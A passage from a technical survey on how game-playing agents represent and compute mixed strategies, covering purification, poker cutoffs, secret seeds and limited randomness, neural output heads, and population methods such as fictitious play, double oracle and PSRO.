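Player 1 therefore has a cutoff above which heads is strictly better and below which tails is, so player 1 has no reason to toss a coin. The same reasoning gives player 2 a cutoff. With ε = 0.1, the cutoffs are best responses to each other at about −0.31 for player 1 and −0.35 for player 2, so the players show heads 65.5% and 67.7% of the time. As ε shrinks towards zero, both frequencies approach 2/3, the equilibrium frequency in the original game.

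According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost all mixed equilibria are limits of deterministic cutoff equilibria in this way. The theorem answers the old objection that an indifferent player has no motive to choose exactly the probabilities that make the opponent indifferent. In Harsanyi's version, the players are not indifferent, and the right frequencies come from small differences in what they want. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add similar disturbances to the payoffs at every possible ending of a game with several moves to study what a player should infer at an information state that equilibrium play never reaches.

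Harsanyi's theorem is less useful for building an agent. A program that only tries to win chips has no private preferences, so its designer would have to invent them. A random mark that doesn't change the payoffs serves the same purpose and reproduces the equilibrium probabilities exactly.

### Poker with a continuum of hands

In some games, the players' hands provide enough private information for a deterministic policy to do the work of a random one. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (Schulze, 2023) reviews a poker model by von Neumann and Morgenstern in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose both players put in one chip. Player 1 can check, in which case the higher hand wins, or bet one more chip. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 can fold or call.

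In equilibrium, player 1 bets every hand below 0.1 or above 0.7 and checks the rest. Player 2 can respond by calling with every hand above 0.4 and folding the others. Neither player needs to randomize, even though player 1 bluffs with the weakest tenth of hands.

We can check the thresholds with arithmetic. One bet in four is a bluff, so if player 2 has a hand between 0.1 and 0.7, calling a bet earns ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. With a hand of 0.1, player 1 earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 by checking and 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8 by betting. With a hand of 0.7, both options earn 0.4. As in Kuhn poker, there is one bluff for every three strong bets, but here player 1 produces that ratio with two thresholds.

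Player 2 also has infinitely many other equilibrium strategies, including random ones, because calling and folding are equally good throughout the range from 0.1 to 0.7. The threshold strategy does better than the others if player 1 makes mistakes. In a version with 100 possible hands, Schulze forced the players to take every action at least 1% of the time, and player 2's computed strategy settled close to a single threshold. Without this constraint, it kept drifting among the equilibria.

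Thresholds also work in a larger version of the game that allows one raise. For a particular choice of stakes, Schulze gives a deterministic equilibrium with eight thresholds for player 1 and six for player 2. With only 100 hands, some randomising remains near the thresholds, but it diminishes as the number of hands grows. A threshold can fall in the middle of a discrete hand, and the player must then randomise between two actions with that hand. The effect is large in Kuhn poker, where each card covers a third of the range.

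A deterministic policy can sometimes use the suits of a player's cards in place of a random choice. Before the shared cards appear in Texas hold'em, an ace and a king of different suits come in twelve equivalent versions, so a player could bluff a quarter of the time by bluffing with three of them and playing the other nine safely. But the bluff would then reveal something about the player's suits, which matter later if the shared cards make a flush possible.

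### A secret seed

If the game provides no suitable mark, the agent can make one. It draws a random number and feeds it, along with its observations, to a deterministic network, which always picks the same action for the same inputs. Drawing a new number at every decision produces a behavioural strategy, while keeping one number for the whole game produces a mixed strategy.

An agent can also draw a short secret key at random and compute all its later choices from it. A *pseudorandom function* takes a key and an input and returns a number. To anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power, the numbers look as if they were drawn at random for each new input. The agent could bluff whenever the function's output for the current history falls in the lowest third of its range.

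The history has to include earlier hands, or at least a count of them. If the agent uses only its current card and the current betting, it gets the same number every time the situation recurs, so it either always bluffs with the jack or never does. An opponent can learn which from a few hands without knowing the key.

An opponent who knows the network's weights learns only the agent's probabilities, which don't help against an equilibrium strategy with fresh noise. If the opponent also knows the noise and the agent's other inputs, it can run the network to compute the next action. In the modified matching pennies game, player 1's average payoff would then fall from 2/3 to 0. A leaked key has the same effect in every later round.

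The harder case is an opponent who knows the program but not the key and tries to work out the key by watching the agent play.

### Repeated games with limited randomness

The *entropy* of a random choice, −Σ p log₂ p, measures its unpredictability in bits. A fixed action has zero entropy, a fair coin has one bit, and a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has about 0.918 bits. Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, determined how much a player limited to a given number of bits per round can guarantee in a long repeated zero-sum game.

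Let U(γ) be the most that a player can guarantee in a single round using at most γ bits of randomness. Neyman and Okada proved that the best average guarantee over many rounds approaches (cav U)(γ), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. The result assumes that the opponent knows the player's strategy and has unlimited computing power.

One example is a form of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 2 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the value is 1. If player 1 has an average of half a bit of randomness per round, spreading it evenly means showing one side 11% of the time, which guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.22. Player 1 does better by tossing a fair coin in half the rounds and playing a fixed action in the rest. This guarantees 1 in the coin-toss rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5. No strategy does better in the long run, because 0.5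 is also the value of cav U at half a bit.

If the total number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average payoff a player can guarantee falls to what a fixed action would secure. In *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* (1999), Neyman and Okada applied this result to players with limited memory. A random choice among machines with m memory states has entropy of at most a constant times m log m. If m log m is small compared with the number of rounds, drawing a machine at random before play guarantees almost nothing beyond what a fixed action would in the long run.

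*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) gives an explicit way to exploit a short seed in ordinary matching pennies with a stake of 1 per round. Suppose an agent derives 1,000 rounds of play from a 128-bit seed. The opponent lists the plans that all 2¹²⁸ seeds produce and predicts the action most of them would take next. After each round, the opponent crosses out the plans that did not match the agent's action.

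If a share p of the remaining plans agrees on the next action, the opponent wins 2p − 1 on average, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining plans falls on average by the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. These two amounts add up to at least 1, so in each round the opponent can expect to win something, learn something about the seed, or both. The logarithm starts at 128 and cannot fall below zero, so over 1,000 rounds the opponent's average total is at least 1,000 − 128 = 872, or 0.872 per round.

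The same argument shows that an agent with (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds can lose γ per round. Budinich and Fortnow proved this bound is tight. If both players choose each move with a random bit until their bits run out and then follow fixed patterns, neither can gain more than γ per round by deviating.

But nobody can go through 2¹²⁸ plans one by one, and Budinich and Fortnow note that the majority rule requires solving counting problems that are probably infeasible in general. They also considered players who must run in polynomial time. For these players, a seed of n^δ bits is enough to closely approximate equilibrium, for any δ > 0 and sufficiently large n, if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

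The link is the *pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. If an efficient opponent could win noticeably against an agent using a generator's output, running that opponent and checking whether it wins would be a polynomial-time test that distinguishes the output from random bits. Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can predict some of the agent's actions better than chance.

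The table shows the opponent's average winnings per round over 1,000 rounds of ordinary matching pennies.

| What the opponent has | Agent with no secret | Agent with a 128-bit seed | Agent with a fresh coin each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program and limited computing power | 1 | close to 0 if the generator is secure | 0 |
| The program and unlimited computing power | 1 | at least 0.872 | 0 |
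| The program and the seed or coin results in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the analysis to all two-player zero-sum games. If a player needs at least β random bits to play an equilibrium strategy once, they need at least nβ bits to play an equilibrium over n rounds. For the modified matching pennies game, this is about 918 bits for 1,000 rounds. A player who falls short of this minimum by a fixed percentage gives an unlimited opponent a fixed average gain per round.

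Hubáček and colleagues also showed that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient opponent could learn enough about a short seed to gain an advantage in games without a weakly dominant action. However, their proof guarantees an expected profit in only one round, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n when averaged over the whole game. They left open whether an efficient opponent can always secure a constant gain per round.

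Outside zero-sum games, players do not always need more randomness as the game gets longer. Hubáček and colleagues describe a game in which both players earn 3 per round by cooperating, and each can punish the other for deviating. In one equilibrium, they cooperate until the last round and then each toss a single coin, however long the game lasts. This arrangement is impossible in a zero-sum game because the players have no joint gain to protect.

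### Determinism and predictability

A deterministic policy can still be unpredictable to its opponent. For example, the opponent can't predict when the player who bluffs on a red mark will bluff, as long as the mark stays hidden. But if developers fix a program's random seed to make their results reproducible, an opponent who learns the seed can predict every action, even if the program samples from the correct probabilities at every decision.

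Exploitability is usually calculated against an opponent who knows the agent's action probabilities but not the individual draws. For a seeded agent, the result is valid only against opponents who do not know the seed and cannot work it out. If the opponent knows the seed, the agent is playing a pure strategy and is as exploitable as that strategy.

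## How does a single network represent a mixed strategy?

A table for Kuhn poker needs twelve rows of probabilities, one for each information state. A neural network instead takes an information state as input and computes a list of numbers, usually one for each action, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities. The part of the network that produces these probabilities is its *output head*. The form of the head limits which mixtures the policy can express, however well the network is trained.

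### Greedy, softmax and regret matching

Some learning methods train the network to estimate q(a), the payoff the player can expect after action a. The agent then plays greedily:

π(a) = 1 for the action with the largest q(a), and 0 for all others

This policy is deterministic unless the largest estimates tie. Rudolph and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy cannot play rock-paper-scissors well, because any such policy is maximally exploitable in that game.

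Against an equilibrium opponent in the modified matching pennies game, perfect value estimates for heads and tails would be equal, so player 1 could not work out from them that it should show heads two times in three. The same is true whenever an equilibrium mixes actions, so the agent has to store the probabilities separately from the values.

A *softmax* head does this with one unrestricted number z(a), called a logit, for each action:

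π(a) = e^z(a) / Σ_b e^z(b)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. To make heads twice as likely as tails, the network has to give heads a logit that is larger by ln 2, or about 0.69. A softmax can express any distribution in which every action has positive probability, but it never gives an action exactly zero. Programs rule out illegal moves by setting the logits for those moves to minus infinity, but a legal move always keeps some probability, even if it is terrible.

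*Regret matching* starts from regrets. The regret r(a) measures how much more the player would have earned in the past by always choosing a at this information state (how a network learns regrets is a matter for a later section). The probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets:

π(a) = max(r(a), 0) / Σ_b max(r(b), 0)

If no regret is positive, the formula is undefined, so the agent typically plays all actions with equal probability. Otherwise, every action with a negative regret gets a probability of exactly zero.

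Here are the three formulas applied to the same numbers:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Regret matching | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The formulas also respond differently to scaling or shifting the outputs. Doubling all three outputs leaves the regret-matching probabilities unchanged but changes the softmax probabilities to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Adding 1 to all three leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the regret-matching probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

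The lack of exact zeros usually has little effect on expected winnings at a single decision. When player 2 holds the king in Kuhn poker and faces a bet, folding loses one chip and calling wins two, so folding one time in a thousand lowers expected winnings by 0.003 chips. In a long game with many bad actions at each decision, these losses can add up. But an agent that keeps trying an action during training can discover that it is better than it first appeared, although learning can stall if the softmax probability becomes tiny.

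D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, compared regret matching and softmax in algorithms that estimate regrets with a learned function instead of storing exact values in a table. Regret matching performed better when the estimation errors were small, but softmax could do better when they were large. This may be because an error can change the softmax probabilities less. For example, suppose the true regrets are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the learned function overestimates the last one by 0.2. The probability of the third action rises from 0 to 0.25 under regret matching, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under softmax. However, softmax already gave this bad action a lot of probability before the error.

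### Actions with several parts

In many games, an action combines several choices, such as which piece to move and where. Giving the network a separate head for each choice and drawing from the heads independently can make good mixtures impossible.

For example, suppose player 1 can attack with unit A or unit B, from the left or from the right. Of the four combinations, only A from the left and B from the right work. Player 2 secretly prepares for one of these two. Player 1 earns 1 for a working attack that player 2 did not prepare for, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 uses each working attack half the time, it earns 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does, and 1/2 is the value of the game.

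Suppose that one head chooses A with probability p and another independently chooses left with probability q. The working attacks then have probabilities pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). If p and q are both 1/2, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, and half of the attacks fail whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can prepare for the likelier working attack, which leaves player 1 with the smaller of the two probabilities. The product of the two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. With independent heads, player 1 can therefore get at most half the value of the game. The forgetful player who has to pick the same side twice faces the same problem.

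*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* gives an example in which the best policy serves vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. If independent heads chose the drink and the food at these frequencies, they would produce a mismatched meal 18% of the time.

More training does not help, since each head can already have exactly the right frequencies. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) makes this point about separate agents that each choose whether to go or wait. Even if every agent learns its own part of an expert's behaviour perfectly, two agents that choose independently can still both go and collide, or both wait and get stuck. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that no independent policy can match a distribution in which exactly one of N agents acts and each is equally likely to be the one. The problem gets worse with more agents. If each acts with probability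 1/N, exactly one acts 50% of the time when N is 2, but only 39% of the time when N is 10.

Independent heads keep the network's output small. A game controller with 20 buttons allows about a million combinations of pressed buttons, but independent heads need only 20 numbers. *Imitation Learning with Concurrent Actions in 3D Games* (2018) used them for this reason, even though they can't represent dependence between buttons, and its policies still outperformed policies that could take only one action at a time.

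In cooperative tasks, the loss is often harmless. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied a game in which the players must choose different roles. Independent policies settled on one fixed assignment of roles, which works as well as any other when nobody is trying to predict it. In the attack game, a fixed choice earns nothing against an opponent who has prepared for it.

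One solution is a *joint* head, which has one logit for each complete combination. In the attack game, this takes four logits. The head can make the two working attacks equally likely and the other two as rare as desired. But the number of logits grows exponentially with the number of parts.

An *autoregressive* head avoids this growth by drawing the parts in order and feeding each result back into the network before the next draw. The probability of a complete action (a₁, …, aₘ) at information state s is

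π(a₁, …, aₘ | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(aₘ | s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

In the attack game, the network first chooses A or B with equal probability. It then chooses left with a probability close to 1 after A and close to 0 after B. Any joint distribution can be factored this way, so the factorization itself doesn't limit which mixed strategies the network can represent, but the network has to compute the factors one after another.

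### How Ataraxos chooses setups and moves

Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues' Stratego agent, uses an autoregressive head for its setups and a compact joint head for its moves. A joint head for the whole setup would need more than 10³³ logits, one for each arrangement of the 40 pieces, which come in 12 types. Independent heads for the 40 squares would be small enough, but they could easily place two Flags or none.

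Ataraxos's *setup network* is a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. It fills the squares one at a time, row by row. At each square, it takes the list of piece types placed so far and outputs a probability for each type that could come next. The program draws a type from these probabilities, adds it to the list and moves to the next square. The probability of a complete setup is the product of the 40 probabilities of the types drawn, so a network with 12.6 million parameters can define a distribution over all possible setups.

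Because each draw depends on the earlier ones, the network can coordinate distant parts of the board. Bombs enclose the Flag in about two-thirds of Ataraxos's setups, which would be very unlikely if the network placed each piece without regard to the others. After the last piece is placed, the program mirrors the setup left to right in a random half of games, so the Flag is equally likely to be on either side. To help with training, the network also predicts the game's result and estimates how unpredictable the rest of the setup is.

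A separate *move network*, with 14.7 million parameters, chooses a piece and its destination. The board has 92 squares that pieces can occupy, which makes 92 × 92 = 8,464 pairs of squares. The network does not need a separate set of weights for each pair. It computes two lists of numbers for every square, one for the square as an origin and one for it as a destination. The score of a move from square i to square j is the dot product of the two lists:

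score(i, j) = origin(i) · destination(j)

The program then assigns probabilities to the legal moves based on their scores. Each score is a key-query product, which transformers also use internally. Sokota and colleagues found that the network learned faster with this method than with simpler heads.

In the attack game, independent softmax heads are equivalent to adding a logit for the unit to a logit for the side, and no such sum can split nearly all the probability evenly between the two working attacks. A network can do this by multiplying instead. If it assigns +s to A and to left, and −s to B and to right, then multiplies the unit's number by the side's, both working attacks score +s² and both failing ones score −s². With s² = 5, a softmax over the four scores gives each working attack almost exactly half the probability, and the failing ones come up less than once in 20,000 draws.

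### Continuous actions

A bid in an auction, a bet in no-limit poker or the angle of a tennis serve can take a huge number of values. For such actions, the network usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. This works well when the best policy is close to a single action.

But suppose an equilibrium plays −1 half the time and 1 half the time. A single Gaussian with the right average is centred on 0, an action the equilibrium never uses. Even with the best σ, which is 1, only about 10% of its draws land within 0.1 of −1 or 1. A narrow Gaussian centred on one of those two actions would make the agent predictable.

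Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, built a test game around this problem. Each player chooses a number between −2 and 2, a₁ for player 1 and a₂ for player 2, and receives a bonus of about 1 for landing very close to −1 or 1. Player 2 also pays player 1 the product (a₁ − 0.4)(a₂ − 0.4). In equilibrium, both players choose −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. They always collect the bonus, and their average choice is 0.4, which makes the expected product zero whatever the opponent does. A Gaussian with a mean of 0.4 misses most of the bonus. If player 1 always chooses 1, player 2 can choose −1 and win 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 from the product, while both still collect the bonus.

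A designer could divide the range into a grid and use a softmax over the grid points. The result depends on where the points are. If neither −1 nor 1 is on the grid, the policy cannot get arbitrarily close to this equilibrium. Grids also grow quickly when an action consists of several numbers. Three simultaneous bids with 100 points each give a million combinations.

#### Noise as an input

Martin and Sandholm (2022), in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, gave the network random numbers as an additional input. The network computes an action

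a = f(o, z)

from the player's observation o and fresh noise z. For a fixed z, the policy is deterministic, so this is a learned version of the secret number from the previous section. In the game with targets at −1 and 1, the network could output −1 when a standard Gaussian input is below −0.52 and 1 when it is above. This gives the right frequencies of 30% and 70%. Since ordinary networks are continuous functions, a few draws would land between the targets, but a steep enough transition makes them rare. Shared noise could also coordinate the two independent heads in the attack game, if both switched at the same value of z.

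The method can also represent continuous mixtures. In the *visibility game*, each player chooses a point between 0 and 1 and earns the distance to the next higher chosen point, or to 1 if there is none. In the two-player equilibrium, each player draws a point x between 0 and 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) with density 1/(1 − x). If u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, the simple function x = 1 − e^(−u) produces exactly this distribution.

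A network of this kind can produce actions easily but does not output their probabilities, which standard policy-gradient training needs. Martin and Sandholm instead nudged the network's weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compared the payoffs, and moved the weights towards the better result. Their networks had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They tested the networks on the visibility game, several auctions and Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their resources among battlefields and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and measured how much the players could gain by deviating.

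Without the noise, the policies became deterministic and performed badly in Colonel Blotto, the visibility game and the auctions that have no deterministic equilibrium. In Colonel Blotto with three battlefields, a single noise number was only slightly better than none, while two or more gave good performance. Two numbers determine how a fixed budget is divided in three, and the equilibrium spreads over a two-dimensional region, but a smooth function of one random number traces only a curve through that region.

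An auction for three chopsticks tested this explanation. Two bidders bid separately on each chopstick, and a pair is worth $1 while a single one is worth nothing. In the known equilibrium, each bidder draws their three bids uniformly from the surface of a tetrahedron, which is two-dimensional even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Networks given two noise numbers performed about as well as those given more. In the visibility game, however, networks learned faster with more than one noise number, although one was sufficient in principle.

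All of these games end after one simultaneous choice, so the experiments do not show how well noise inputs work when a policy must coordinate many decisions. *Diffusion policies* extend the idea by turning noise into an action in several steps, and *DiffNash* (2026) applies them to equilibria in high-dimensional continuous games.

#### Learned mixtures of Gaussians

Kubíček and colleagues took a more direct approach and had the network output several Gaussians and a probability for each:

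π(a) = w₁ N(a; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(a; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here N(a; μ, σ²) is the density of a Gaussian, and the weights w add up to 1. The agent picks one of the K Gaussians according to the weights, then draws an action from it. Two narrow Gaussians at −1 and 1 with weights 0.3 and 0.7 nearly reproduce the equilibrium above. In games such as poker, discrete actions like folding and calling get their own weights.

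Training adjusts the Gaussians' positions as well as their weights, so the policy is like a grid whose points can move. Two Gaussians should be enough for the game with two targets, but the method needed three to find the equilibrium reliably. If there are only two and both start above 1, small adjustments are unlikely to move either one to −1. A finite mixture also cannot exactly match an equilibrium that spreads over a continuous range, as in the visibility game.

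Kubíček and colleagues compared their method with three others in multi-step games. They used continuous-bet versions of Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker, and Colonel Blotto with three or five turns. One of the other methods was PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a single Gaussian. The other two, NFSP and PSRO, train a series of best responses and combine them. The mixtures used four Gaussians.

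PPO got close to equilibrium only in Leduc poker. The mixtures outperformed NFSP and matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. But PSRO adds a Gaussian policy at every iteration, and Kubíček and colleagues acknowledge that it gets closer to equilibrium with enough training time. They calculated exact exploitability only for Kuhn poker. In the other games, they trained an opponent to estimate it, and some of the Blotto estimates were negative. True exploitability is never negative, so the trained opponents had missed better responses.

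They then trained a network for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em on a single graphics processor for four days. It used five Gaussians for bet size and discrete options for folding, checking or calling, and going all-in. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the network won 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7 thousandths, so the two were roughly equal. This is a good result for a network that plays without search, but drawing with one opponent does not show that it has low exploitability.

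### What the input must contain

However good its output head is, a network can only give different probabilities to situations it can distinguish. Formally, a policy takes the whole information state as input, including the player's own past actions. A deterministic policy could omit these actions because the network could in principle reconstruct them from earlier observations, but randomly sampled actions can't be reconstructed this way, so the input has to include them.

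In Kuhn poker, the card and the betting so far fit easily into the network's input. A game of Stratego can last for hundreds of moves, so Ataraxos's move network receives a summary of the history. In this summary, 455 grids the size of the board record facts such as where each piece started, whether it has moved, and which pieces it has threatened or run away from. Another 32 grids show the most recent moves. The summary leaves out some of the older history, which may cause the problems with imperfect recall described earlier. Ataraxos's results show that a carefully chosen summary can support superhuman play, but they do not measure how much the missing details weaken that play.

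*Recurrent* networks are another option. They carry a list of numbers from one move to the next and update it with each new observation. Training determines what the list stores, but its size is fixed, so it is also a summary and may lose information. Martin and Sandholm suggest using recurrent networks to extend noise inputs to games with several moves, and the version of Ataraxos that plays the cooperative card game Hanabi has a two-layer recurrent network.

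Sokota and colleagues tried Stratego networks that process the history directly. With the same amount of computing, these networks were much better at predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. For choosing moves, the extra time and memory they needed cancelled out the benefit, but Sokota and colleagues expect such networks to play better with enough computing.

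## How can a strategy be held as a mixture of several policies?

Some training methods produce several policies instead of one. Each policy may be deterministic and easy to beat, but the collection can still be hard to exploit if the agent secretly draws one policy before each game and follows it to the end. This is a mixed strategy whose components are whole policies. The agent must store the policies and one probability for each, however long the game is.

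The agent cannot in general draw a new policy from the mixture at every decision. In the earlier game of picking the same side twice, an agent that redrew between policy L (always left) and policy R (always right) before each pick would fail to match its first pick half the time.

### The equivalent single policy

By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can replace a mixture of policies with one behavioural policy. Finding it requires three quantities for each policy k: the probability λₖ of drawing policy k, the probability πₖ(a | s) that it takes action a at information state s, and its *own reach* xₖ(s), which is the product of the player's own action probabilities under policy k on the way to s.

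If the player draws policy k, its realisation probability for reaching s and then choosing a is xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s). Averaging over the draw gives Σₖ λₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s), and the same average for reaching s is Σₖ λₖ xₖ(s). As in the sequence form, the action's probability is the ratio of the two:

π(a | s) = Σₖ λₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σₖ λₖ xₖ(s)

The probabilities of the deal and of the opponent's choices multiply every term in the formula by the same factor, so they cancel. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use this formula to average policies in poker.

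For example, suppose an agent draws policy A or policy B with equal probability. Policy A reaches a certain information state with probability 0.1 and always calls there. Policy B reaches it with probability 0.9 and never calls. The equivalent policy calls with probability

(0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

The plain average of the two calling probabilities is 0.5, which is wrong because an agent that has reached this state is nine times as likely to be using policy B as the other policy. The formula weights each policy by the probability that the agent is using it, given that the agent has reached this state. In the left-right game, only policy L can have picked left, so the equivalent policy always picks left again, whereas a plain average would pick right half the time.

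An agent with many large networks does not have to compute the equivalent policy. It can draw one member instead, which produces the same play and requires running only one network per move. Like a realisation plan, the equivalent policy does not define an action at any state that no member reaches.

### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, builds a collection for each player out of best responses:

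1. Each player starts with an arbitrary strategy.
2. Each player computes a best response to the average of the opponent's strategies so far.
3. Each player adds this response to its own collection and gives all members equal weight.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In the modified matching pennies game, player 1's best response is heads when player 2 has shown heads more than two-thirds of the time, and player 2's is heads when player 1 has shown heads less than two-thirds of the time. If both start with heads and choose heads in a tie, player 1 shows heads in 13 of the first 20 rounds (65%) and player 2 in 11 (55%), both still short of the equilibrium frequency of 67%. Each best response is a single side of the coin, so an agent that kept only the latest one would be completely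 predictable.

The averages can converge slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, up to a constant factor. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it required an adversary to break ties between best responses. Wang (2025) removed this requirement in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game that has ten pure strategies per player and no ties after the first step. The error in that game shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

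*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extended this to every rate of the form t^(−1/k), for whole numbers k of at least 2. The game for a given k has (k + 1)² − 5 pure strategies per player. With k = 4, each player has 20 pure strategies, and cutting the error to a tenth eventually takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at Karlin's rate.

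In games with several moves, the average has to be reach-weighted, meaning that each policy's action probabilities at a decision point are weighted by how likely that policy is to reach it. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* notes that fictitious play loses its convergence guarantee without this weighting.

The 2018 paper updates the average with the two-policy case of the formula above. After t rounds, playing the new average is equivalent to picking, before each game, either the old average (with probability 1 − 1/t) or the newest response (with probability 1/t). A player can therefore store one running average and discard the individual responses. But the exact update has to visit every information state, which *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) describes as requiring too much computation for large games.

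### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, even if it was a poor early one. *Double oracle*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, calculates the weights instead:

1. Each player starts with a small set of strategies.
2. The algorithm computes the expected payoff of each pairing. This gives a *metagame*, in which a player's only choice is which member of its set to use.
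3. It finds an equilibrium of the metagame, which assigns a probability to each member.
4. Each player computes a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, choosing from all strategies in the full game.
5. If neither response gains anything, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the players add the responses to their sets and return to step 2.

In the modified matching pennies game, suppose each player's set starts with only heads. Player 2's best response is tails, so player 2 adds it. In the new metagame, player 2 always shows tails, so player 1 adds tails too. The metagame now contains the whole game, and solving it gives the exact equilibrium, in which both players show heads with probability two-thirds.

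In a finite game, double oracle must stop, because it adds a new pure strategy in every round until it converges. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that it can take exponentially long in games with several moves. Their results depend on which equilibrium or best response the algorithm picks when there are several. Koller and Megiddo showed that an equilibrium never needs more pure strategies than the game has endings, but double oracle may have to add many more before it finds the ones that make up an equilibrium.

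### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies double oracle to games too large for exact best responses. It trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to play against the opponent's current mixture, then adds the network to the collection. It estimates the metagame's payoffs by simulating games between the members.

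Training takes the most computation because, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, each iteration involves solving an entire reinforcement learning problem. The metagame also grows. With ten policies per player, it has 100 pairings, and adding one policy to each side creates 21 more to simulate. The final agent must store every network it might draw from its mixture.

PSRO's stopping test is also less reliable than double oracle's. When a trained network does not beat the current mixture, the mixture may be close to equilibrium, or the training may have failed to find a better response.

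### Switching policies during a game

In ordinary PSRO, a player draws one policy and keeps it for the whole game. If one policy opens well and another finishes well, PSRO has to train a new network to combine them. *Extensive-form double oracle* instead lets the player choose among its policies' actions at each decision, so a few policies can produce many plans.

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. Its metagame is a simplified game tree that leaves out much of what players observe. Each branch at a player's decision point represents a trained network, which the player follows until their next decision point in the tree. The network still receives the player's full observations, so its actions can depend on details that the tree omits.

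If the algorithm adds each new network at every decision point, the tree grows too quickly, to as many as 3,000 or 4,000 information states after five rounds of training. Konicki and colleagues instead add it at a fixed number of points, M. They favour points that players reach often and where the new network most improves the player's payoff.

They tested the method on a bargaining game, in which two players divide a set of items and each has a private fallback offer, and on a variant of the card game Goofspiel. In the bargaining game, players had less to gain by deviating under the method than under ordinary PSRO, even with M = 1. M values of 4 and 8 worked best, because higher values create larger trees, which spread a fixed number of simulated games over more branches. Neither game was zero-sum, so the experiments do not show that the method would produce less exploitable poker or Stratego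 agents.

### Choosing a small portfolio

A program may also use a few policies to represent everything an opponent could do. Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games*, call such a set a *portfolio*. They measure its quality by finding player 1's equilibrium strategy in a game where player 2 can use only the portfolio, then calculating how exploitable that strategy is when player 2 can use any strategy.

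The strategies in an equilibrium's support may seem the obvious ones to include. This game, based on one of their counterexamples, shows why they can be a poor choice. The numbers are player 2's payments to player 1:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays Z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

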